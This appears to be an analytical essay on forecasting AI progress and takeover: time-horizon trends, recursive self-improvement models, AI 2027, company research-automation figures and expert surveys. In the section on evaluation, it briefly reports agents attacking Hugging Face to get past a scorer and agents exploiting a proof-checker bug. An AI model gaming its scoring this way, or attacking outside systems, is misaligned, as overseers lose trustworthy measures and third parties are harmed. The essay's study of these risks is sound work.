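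*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the 228 tasks and 26 AI models without METR's assumption that every tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, which may explain part of the rapid rise after GPT-4. Above 30 minutes, METR's assumption fits fairly well, which is reassuring for projections from today's level, but it remains untested at hundreds of hours.

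In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) makes the more radical objection that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like a thermometer's, so whether progress looks exponential or slow depends on the chosen axis. This is a good reason to distrust statements such as "AI is becoming twice as capable every four months". The objection is weaker against a forecast that models will complete 2,000-hour software tasks by a given year, because that forecast makes sense whatever one thinks capability is.

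### Two other trend lines

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, avoids some of these problems by combining many benchmarks. A statistical model gives each AI model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, with the values that best match the published results. Harder benchmarks can then replace those that have become too easy, and nobody needs to time people. The unit is arbitrary, since Epoch set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

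On this scale, GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023 and GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026. Epoch estimates recent growth at about 14 points a year. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, which would make 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months. This agrees well with METR's trend but doesn't independently confirm it, because the rule comes from models that METR had tested, and both measures rely on tasks with answers that are easy to check.

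AISI has measured a trend in hacking, which is closer to what a takeover would need. Late in 2025 it estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. By May 2026 the newest models were above that trend. Seven doublings would take 4.7 years at the estimated rate, but only 2.3 years if the length doubled every four months. A trend that researchers have to revise within half a year is an unreliable basis for a five-year forecast, though in this case the revision was towards faster progress.

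### From the benchmark to real work

Forecasts of takeover that start from such a chart usually treat three steps as one. The first is from current results to higher ones on the same measure, for example from 16-hour to 2,000-hour software tasks. The second is from the measure to real work, and the third is from real work to acting against people who resist. The discussion so far covers only the first step, which is the only one that is strictly trend extrapolation.

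METR warns against treating its horizon as a measure of real work. Its contractors start each task without background knowledge, as a new employee would, and an experienced colleague might finish much sooner. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that can't be scored automatically. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. In other fields the horizon grows at a similar pace but from very different levels, and METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work.

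METR has been adding tests that need more judgement. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments to rate. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI for its November update, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also rated philosophical arguments less well than people did.

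AI companies have begun to publish figures on their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents completed real research tasks without help. From March to October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied widely by kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing some of the code that runs finished models. By comparison, a model with a 16-hour horizon on METR's scale should complete well over half of four-to-eight-hour tasks.

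Naam concludes from such data that the famous charts are wrong about the real world. He estimates that the horizon at 80% success is about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after allowing for impossible or badly described tasks. Projections from the ECI are 33 times as high as his figure for OpenAI. Part of this gap may come from whose working time is measured, since an expert who knows the project can be up to ten times as fast as METR's contractors. Adjusting for a tenfold difference would leave a factor of about three.

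Even the full factor of 33 is only five doublings, or 20 months at the usual pace. If the gap stayed the same, agents would reach the forecast level on real work less than two years late. Naam recognises this, and mainly argues that the gap is widening. OpenAI's figures partly support this. A curve of METR's form, drawn through the two success rates for each month, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, or one doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. On this rough calculation, agents became much better at hard tasks but hardly more dependable at short ones.

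The 80% figures are the weaker part of the calculation because they lie far below two hours, where neither success rate applies. Researchers may also have given the agents harder tasks as they came to trust them more, which would hide some of the improvement. Seven months of data from one company can't show whether the gap between performance on the benchmark and on real work is steady or growing. But they do show that a 16-hour benchmark result doesn't mean agents can dependably do two days of work.

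### From work to opponents

Task length doesn't measure how much other people resist what someone is trying to do. Writing a complicated program and winning over a hostile committee might each take a person two weeks, but only the second involves opponents. METR's tasks contain none, not even ones like the customers who talked models into bad deals in Anthropic's office shop.

No research group has repeatedly measured, on one scale, how well successive models succeed against determined human opposition. Forecasters therefore have no trend to extend for that ability, even if METR's trend in time horizons continues. Anyone who argues from a 2,000-hour horizon to the defeat of organised humanity is arguing by analogy, and has to defend the analogy separately.

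Opponents can use AI too, which also changes what an exponential trend implies. If an attacker and a defender both have models whose horizons double every four months, both improve enormously but neither gains on the other. The attacker's advantage depends on how far ahead its model is. At this rate, a model three months ahead of the defenders' best has a horizon 1.7 times as long, and a model one year ahead has a horizon eight times as long. These ratios stay constant while both sides improve at the same rate, and grow only if the attacker's AI improves faster.

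## Forecasts that depend on AI speeding up AI research

One developer's AI could pull ahead of everyone else's if it sped up the research that produces its successors. Forecasters who give a date for superintelligence usually rely on this feedback, because they can't get there by extrapolating benchmark results alone. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that if a machine could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Economists who have modelled the process think this is less certain. Better machines do more research, but further advances may also be harder to find, and the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

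### When feedback speeds up and when it fades

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

yearly gain in *A* = *c* × *A*^(1−*b*) × *S*^*l*.

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when better methods let a developer train an equally capable model with half the computing power. *S* is research effort, and *c* is a constant that sets the pace. The exponent *l* measures how much extra effort helps. If *l* is 0.5, four times the effort produces only twice the output. The exponent *b* measures how much harder research becomes as the easy discoveries run out.

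A company whose researchers are all human has to hire more of them to raise *S*. If AI does the research, *S* can rise with *A*, because more efficient methods let the company run more or better AI researchers on the same chips. In the simplest case, *S* is proportional to *A*, so the percentage growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(*l*−*b*). Each doubling of *A* then takes 2^(*b*−*l*) times as long as the one before, so growth speeds up if *l* is larger than *b* and slows down if *l* is smaller.

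The table works this out for three cases in which the first doubling takes a year.

| | *l* = 0.8, *b* = 0.5 | *l* = *b* | *l* = 0.5, *b* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 9.7 months | 12 months | 14.8 months |
| Fifth doubling | 5.2 months | 12 months | 27.6 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.8 months | 12 months | 78 months |
| All ten (a thousandfold gain) | 4.7 years | 10 years | 30 years |

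When *l* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.5, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 5.3 years. Infinite growth is impossible, so some limit would stop the process first. When *l* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.8, the same thousandfold gain takes three decades. Forecasters therefore need good estimates of *l* and *b*, which they don't have.

It is hard to tell from the early doublings which case applies, because with noisy measurements an observer could easily mistake a second doubling of 10 or 15 months for steady growth. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same point with a "reproduction number", like the one for an epidemic, which is above 1 when each improvement leads to a larger one. The number could rise above 1 before anyone sees AI research accelerate. Progress can also be fast when the number is not above 1, for instance because companies keep buying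 more chips.

### AI 2027 and the models behind it

The best-known forecast of this kind is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four coauthors published in April 2025. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain trains a series of AI systems that each help build the next. Agent-1, ready in late 2025, is very good at helping with AI research. By September 2027, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any person, and 300,000 copies of it run at about 50 times human thinking speed. A superintelligent Agent-5 follows, and in the darker of the scenario's two endings, AI replaces humanity.

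AI 2027 first estimates when AI would outperform a company's best programmers, partly by extending METR's trend in time horizons. It then estimates how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence, using a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster research on algorithms goes with AI than without it. It puts the multiplier at about 5 for a superhuman coder and 25 for a superhuman researcher. METR's trend is a measurement, but the multipliers are judgements, as is the estimate of how long people would need to do the remaining research alone.

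A simplified calculation shows how much depends on these judgements. It assumes that people alone would need either four or ten years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher, and that the multiplier rises by a steady percentage as the work advances.

| Time people alone would need | Multiplier rises from 5 to 25 | Multiplier rises from 2 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 5 months | 17 months |
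| 10 years | 12 months | 43 months |

The step takes between five months and three and a half years, and a reader could not have worked out which to expect from any 2025 benchmark result. Reaching superintelligence takes further steps, and forecasters have to judge the difficulty and multiplier for each one.

In December 2025, the same group published a new version, the AI Futures Model, which simulates the feedback continuously as AI takes over coding and then the choice of which experiments to run, a skill the group calls research taste. Measured inputs include time horizons and the growth of computing power. The modellers have to judge how long a time horizon an AI needs before it can do all of a company's coding, whether later doublings of the horizon come more easily, and how quickly research taste improves. The new model put the full automation of coding about three years later than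 the old one, mostly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

The required time horizon alone can move the forecast date by a year or two. If the horizon doubles every four months, a requirement ten times as long adds 13 months, and one a hundred times as long adds 27. Nobody can check the requirement in advance, since no company has yet handed all its coding to AI.

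### Marcus's objection and the case for scenarios

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that the scenario's central claims aren't backed by metrics. The scenario predicts that superhuman AI will have a larger impact than the Industrial Revolution, but doesn't explain how to measure that impact or discuss studies of AI's effect on productivity. Its technical appendix argues only that superhuman coding could arrive in 2027, and only one of the appendix's three forecasts put the chance of that at 50% or higher. The developments predicted to follow superhuman coding, including the AI takeover, have less support.

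Marcus also complains that the later agents appear without any explanation of how they would be achieved. Agent-2 improves by training on data that its own copies produce. This works for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. But nobody knows how to produce reliable data about, say, a drone war between India and Pakistan. This is probably his strongest objection, because a takeover would depend on judgement about situations of that kind.

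His calculation of the odds is less convincing. He supposes that the scenario needs eight independent things to happen, each with a 5% chance, which gives a combined probability of about 4 in 100 billion. But he has no metrics for the 5% either. With a 50% chance for each, the combined probability is 0.4%, and with 80% it is 17%. The events also aren't independent, since an AI that was very good at research would make the later breakthroughs more likely. And the calculation covers only one scenario, while a takeover could happen in many other ways.

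*AI 2027* doesn't claim that events will follow its script. It argues that writing out a future month by month exposes gaps and connections that an abstract forecast can hide, much as armies learn from war games. Specific predictions also let others say where they disagree and check later who was right. These are good reasons to write scenarios, but a detailed story tends to feel more likely than a vague one, although each added detail can only make it less likely. The models behind *AI 2027* are therefore a better basis for a forecast than its story.

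### What AI companies report about their own research

Marcus doubted in 2025 that AI agents would soon be of much use in AI research. Companies now report that they are, though most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic says its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that "leads" is level 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, meaning the AI does most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work is at level 3 or above, where the AI does at least large parts of a task under close direction. None of the work has reached level 5, full autonomy.

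Anthropic compiled the figures from internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that companies have no standard method for such measurements, and that having AI systems rate AI's own work is another weakness. Even an accurate share wouldn't show how much AI speeds up research. If Claude led the easiest quarter of the tasks, the remaining tasks could still limit how fast research goes.

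Figures for code output have a similar problem. Anthropic's engineers merged roughly eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* cites a fivefold rise in code commits per engineer in six months. The researchers who reported the fivefold rise warn that more code isn't necessarily better code.

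People have also become the bottleneck. Human review of code now limits the pace at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs* reports that agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond. Engineers call this effect Amdahl's law. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it eight times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double its speed.

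OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which does well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. This self-reported description is generous, because by OpenAI's own October figures the agents finished only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help.

Outside researchers have tested whether AI can do more than carry out instructions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that the agents were weaker at judgement than at programming.

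### Has research actually sped up?

Anthropic's estimates of its overall speed are more cautious than its figures for code. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The evidence for such statements has been weak. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the report's February edition and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion on automated research. The company had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR thought the small sample and the question wording made the answers nearly uninformative.

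METR then did its own study, with access to Anthropic's internal data and staff from August 12 to October 29. METR published the results in November, and Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* summarises them. METR estimated that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributes around 80% of the speed-up to AI and found that growth in computing power didn't explain the speed-up. Researchers still used the models mainly as assistants.

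This is the best available evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, and it is newer than the August estimate, but it has serious limitations. The index of progress is Anthropic's own and covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow. Anthropic was allowed to remove confidential information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than usual.

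### How close the feedback is to sustaining itself

A twofold speed-up could be a one-time gain from a better tool. Self-sustaining acceleration, as Cunningham and colleagues define it, means that AI keeps speeding up progress in AI even if the numbers of researchers and chips stop growing. They calculate that this requires

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1.

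The return to research is the ratio *l*/*b* from the simpler model. The team estimates it from past growth. Algorithmic efficiency tripled each year while research effort roughly tripled, so the ratio is about 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The feedback just sustains itself if those 4.5 points in turn double research effort, or about 15% more effort for each ECI point.

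The actual figure appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, AI had little or no proven benefit for engineers. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so a doubling of efficiency would raise research effort by less than half. The gain would have had to be about twelvefold to reach the threshold.

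Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback isn't yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger. Their inputs are rough enough to change the answer:

- They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. If the true gain was twofold, the figure is only about 4% a point.
- One estimate they cite has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. With research effort unchanged, this lowers the threshold to about 7%, and the feedback would already be self-sustaining.
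- OpenAI says that the share of its research computing devoted to coding by AI grew a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is therefore growing much faster than threefold a year, the threshold is higher than 15%.

In informal polls at Anthropic in October, some employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, according to Diario Popular. If those reports are accurate, the feedback would be close to the threshold. But that conclusion depends heavily on employees' assessments of themselves, and people are poor judges of how much faster a tool makes them. METR's estimate of overall progress is far lower.

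Researchers already use AI assistance daily, so it is at maturity grade 5 for many coding tasks. Self-sustaining acceleration is still at grade 1 because nobody has shown it. Revenue from better models could also help start it by paying for more chips, but Cunningham and colleagues expect this larger economic feedback to be slower.

### Frictions, and why some may be minor

Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind describe recursive improvement as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence. The others are larger models with more computing power, fundamentally new methods, and large groups of cooperating agents. Developers can pursue all four at once, so an obstacle on one route needn't stop progress on the others. AI can improve itself by writing better code, producing data that later models learn from, or dividing work among specialised agents and using the savings to run more of them.

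Research tends to get harder as a field matures. Keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. The DeepMind team thinks this may slow AI-driven research only slightly. Training 18 times as many people takes many years, but a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers within hours by moving chips from other work. The team also estimates that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, after little more than a year, the larger group would cost no more to run than the original one did.

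AI research seems to get harder much faster than chip research did, so the comparison with Moore's law understates the friction. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, developers have had to triple their effort every year to keep efficiency growing at a constant rate. At that pace, they would need 18 times the effort after 2.6 years, an increase that took about half a century in chip research. Tenfold yearly growth in the number of AI researchers would still be enough, but only a factor of about three comes from better algorithms, and the rest comes from better chips and higher spending. If companies stopped adding chips, AI would gain researchers only about as fast as the research got harder.

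Experiments also limit how much AI can speed up research, because an AI researcher that thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for results. Some experiments use laboratories or factories, and a better chip design is no use until someone manufactures the chip. Experiments run on computers also take time and chips. By one estimate, about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than to the final training of its products. More capable researchers might choose better experiments and need fewer of them, but nobody knows how many fewer.

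Some new algorithms also work well only in very large models. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case, in which an improvement counts only if there is enough computing power to use it. In that case, an AI could make the algorithms a hundred times better with almost no benefit until its owner bought many more chips. Buying and running them takes money, electricity and permission to build data centres. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Governments could also slow AI down deliberately, although competition between countries gives them a reason not to.

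The "abstraction barrier" is a more speculative hypothesis that a model trained on human writing can recombine human concepts but can't form fundamentally new ones. Genewein and colleagues think it very unlikely that a modern model whose training data contained only science from before Newton could reason its way to general relativity. If the barrier exists, a superintelligence might have to learn new concepts slowly from the physical world.

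Even so, this barrier might not stop the feedback. Past gains in efficiency came mostly from many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs, and large groups of AI systems could keep finding such changes without a new scientific concept. The barrier would matter more for weapons or machines that depend on unknown science.

### Improvement without a reliable score

Genewein and colleagues consider evaluation one of the most plausible practical barriers. To improve, an AI needs a signal that shows whether a change made it better. Automatic tests provide that signal quickly, but a system under strong pressure to raise its score may exploit a flaw in the test rather than improve. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face while trying to get past a scoring program.

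The DeepMind team describes a smaller case in which agents at a simulated mathematics conference had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents protested, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. The researchers who ran the simulation think these agents could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish it. AI supervisors might therefore help, but they would have to resist persuasion by the agents they supervise.

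Even if the tests are accurate, the feedback may improve only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which matter in the rest of the economy. The feedback depends only on the narrow ones, so AI could become much better at programming and mathematics while improving slowly at less predictable work.

Narrow progress can also come in short spurts. Suppose that two parts of a training process each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part ten times as efficient makes the whole process about 1.8 times as efficient, and no further improvement to it could make the process more than twice as efficient. Further gains would require AI to improve the other part.

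The abilities a takeover needs differ greatly in how easily a program can score them. Hacking has quick, clear results, so it could improve along with programming. Strategy against organised human opposition has no automatic test, and an attempt might take years to produce one result. An AI that is very good at research might find a way to learn strategy from much less experience, and Cunningham and colleagues mention such methods as one way narrow progress could become broad. Forecasts of a rapid takeover depend on that happening, and the evidence of faster AI research doesn't yet show that it has.

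## Expert surveys and the record of past forecasts

Models of feedback need numbers that nobody has measured, such as how long people without AI help would take to get from AGI to superintelligence. Forecasters estimate these numbers using their own judgement or that of experts they survey. How useful the answers are depends on what the survey asked and how accurate similar judgements have been.

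### What the panels say

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same experts every month, along with superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) says little earlier work had systematically mapped what these groups believe about AI. The panel includes computer scientists, economists and people from industry. In spring 2026 it answered a question about AGI, which the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines strictly. To count as AGI, a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost at most five times as much as the human work.

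AI Impacts surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences and in one journal. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest AI Impacts survey, which collected answers in December 2024 but appeared only in September 2026. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts. Its "weakly general AI" has to pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, and do well on a language test, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. Its "first general AI system" must pass a harder Turing test and tests of knowledge and programming, and direct a robot to assemble a model car. The table shows the Metaculus forecasts as they stood in July 2026.

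| Who answered | What has to exist | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, about 1,800 forecasters | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, about 1,900 forecasters | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts' researchers | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| The Institute's superforecasters | AGI as the Institute defines it, if the panel recognises it before 2100 | 2047 |
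| The Institute's experts | The same | 2050 |
| AI Impacts' researchers | Machines able to take over every occupation completely | 2098 |

### How the wording moves the date

The two dates from AI Impacts can't both be right. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people could also take over every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that some participants are asked about tasks and others about occupations, and that the occupations question has produced later dates in every survey. The gap was 56 years in the latest survey, while the date for tasks moved by only 19 years between the 2016 and 2024 surveys, from 2061 to 2042. The organisers don't know why the gap is so large.

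Definitions don't explain all the differences between the panels' forecasts. AI Impacts' first question also covers physical work, so it should be harder to satisfy than the Institute's definition of AGI, yet the AI Impacts panel gave an earlier date. The Institute's panel includes economists and policy researchers, who may expect slower change than people who build AI systems.

A forecast date can also look earlier than it is when it depends on a condition. The Institute's median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median date of 2050 assumes that this happens. Multiplying 80% by the 50% chance implied by that median date gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and the overall chance reaches 50% only around 2057. These figures are approximate because combining medians doesn't give any one person's forecast.

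The panel is also predicting its own future opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct an early report because of a similar question, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. It had presented panelists' guesses about how many of their colleagues would choose a scenario as if they were the scenario's probability. Someone who expects a fifth of the panel to call progress "rapid" doesn't necessarily think rapid progress has a 20% chance.

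### Dates and probabilities instead of feasibility

The date an expert gives for an AI capability combines several judgements, including whether the capability is possible, how much companies will invest in it and what it will cost. An expert who answers 2050 might think it will be feasible by 2035 but too expensive for another fifteen years.

Some surveys cover specific abilities, but mostly ordinary ones. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 researchers when various milestones would be feasible. The researchers gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment website from scratch or adapt a language model to a new task. None of the three panels was asked when an AI could form and carry out a plan to control humanity.

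AI Impacts comes closest to asking whether AI could take over when it asks for the chance that AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer in the latest survey was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the average was 18%. But these figures don't show what respondents think about capability. One person might answer 10% because they think AI will certainly be able to take over but has only a 10% chance of trying and succeeding. Another might think AI has a 20% chance of being able to take over and, if it is able, a 50% chance of trying and succeeding.

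Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a survey of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. About 22% said that AGI already exists, and another 44% expected it within five years. But 52% said that reaching it would require a fundamental breakthrough. If the same people answered both questions, at least 18% said both that AGI exists or will arrive within five years and that it requires a breakthrough. They either expect the breakthrough soon or hadn't compared their answers. The survey's definition of AGI was also much looser than the Institute's, requiring only that a system match a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks.

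### Predictions from 1958 to 2012

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". They still aren't, more than forty years after his deadline. In 1958 he and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but a computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997.

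People remember embarrassing predictions, so famous failures don't show how predictions usually turn out. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala therefore collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI for *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. Experts' predictions were similar to those of amateurs and to older predictions that had already failed.

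Armstrong and Sotala explain this with research on when experts can be trusted. Experts tend to judge well if they quickly learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. Someone who predicts human-level AI in twenty years gets no such feedback. A stock answer can still be correct. A prediction of 15 to 25 years made in 2012 points to 2027 to 2037, which includes both of the Metaculus dates. The researchers in AI Impacts' survey gave 2042, which was 18 years away at the time, so their answer also fits the old habit of predicting 15 to 25 years ahead.

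Some long-range forecasts of technology have been accurate. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) checked forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020 and rated their overall accuracy as quite high. Forecasts about gathering and processing information did significantly better than forecasts about physical effects, such as those of weapons and vehicles. This supports some caution about forecasts of AI takeover that depend on new machines as well as new software. But the military forecasters were mostly extrapolating from technologies that armies already had and were paying to improve, while an AI takeover has no precedent to extrapolate from.

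### Recent forecasts and their results

The best recent evidence comes from surveys that fixed their questions in advance, because nobody could choose the examples afterwards. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a four-month tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters. One question was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and Forecasting Research Institute (2025) gives the result. Another group of 421 people predicted the AI results of 2025 about a year ahead, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with what happened. The table also includes the panel's spring 2026 forecast of METR's 80% time horizon and the forecast for the laboratory trial with beginners.

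| Question | Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Happened in July 2025 | Too slow |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| OSWorld (simple computer use), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Too slow |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Almost none |
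| RE-Bench (machine learning research), end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Almost none |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts) | 3.1 hours by May | Probably too slow |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| Americans who call computers or technological progress the country's main problem, end of 2025 | 2% | 0.6% | Too fast |
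| Beginners with AI who complete the core laboratory tasks | 27% | 5.2% | Too fast |

The time horizon forecast was almost out of date before the survey closed. METR's best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. On May 8, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 3 hours 6 minutes. The experts expected the horizon to reach eight hours only by 2030, and the superforecasters by 2028. Eight hours is about 1.4 doublings from the May 8 figure, which would take five to nine months at the rates METR has measured, so progress would have to slow sharply for the experts to be right.

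The Institute's panel also answered questions about LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems. The Institute later concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Sceptical researchers have also underestimated AI, for instance when they concluded that language models couldn't plan.

These results partly support a common view that AI reaches benchmark scores earlier than experts expect but changes the world later. The laboratory trial fits this view well, and so does the example of radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still need radiologists. Epoch AI quotes a similar observation by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, that models become impressive as fast as optimists predict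 but useful only as fast as pessimists predict.

Revenue is the main exception. Half of the 421 forecasters thought machines would do every task better than people by 2030, an unusually fast timeline, but the group still underestimated the companies' revenue by almost half. Simon and Newell's chess prediction is an exception in the other direction. It concerned a test with clear rules but was almost thirty years too early.

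Whether a forecast turns out too high or too low also depends on who makes it. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, sketched AI revenue growing to an annual rate of about $100 billion. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* finds revenue well behind that sketch. Revenue therefore grew more slowly than one bold forecaster expected, but faster than most members expected in a group that was itself bolder than almost anyone else. Experts as a whole have recently been too cautious about benchmarks, but the record doesn't support applying the same correction to every forecast.

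### AI 2027, graded by its authors

*AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems help build their successors, contains enough numbers for readers to check it against events. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates how fast each quantity moved as a percentage of the scenario's pace, so 50% means half as fast. It puts overall progress at about 65%, which the project raised to about 75% in July 2026.

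The scenario's errors do not follow the usual pattern. It expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the way. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the forecast, reaching a rate of about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. The scenario also put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals. The forecasters now think that the leading American companies were at most two months apart. This affects how plausible a takeover is, because a small lead gives one developer's AI less of an advantage over everyone else's.

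The overall grade depends heavily on the method. The 65% comes from averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%, partly because seven of them concern computing power. The time horizon was at either 66% or 104% of the expected pace, depending on whether one compares it with the original graph, which contained an error, or the corrected one. The reasons given for preferring 65% are sensible, but someone who disliked the scenario could defend a different grade.

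The authors have since revised their forecasts more than once. At the start of 2026, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quoted the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, as saying that things were going "somewhat slower" than the scenario. The table lists the forecasts he made during the rest of the year.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
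| January 2026 | A company would rather lose its programmers than its coding AI | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | The same | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | A company would rather lose its researchers than its research AI | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | The same | During 2027 |

The change in April came partly from measurements showing faster progress and partly from a new judgement. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon needed for full coding automation from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. By August the group considered forecasting from time horizons very weak. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) admits that there may be no particular time horizon that corresponds to full automation, and prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

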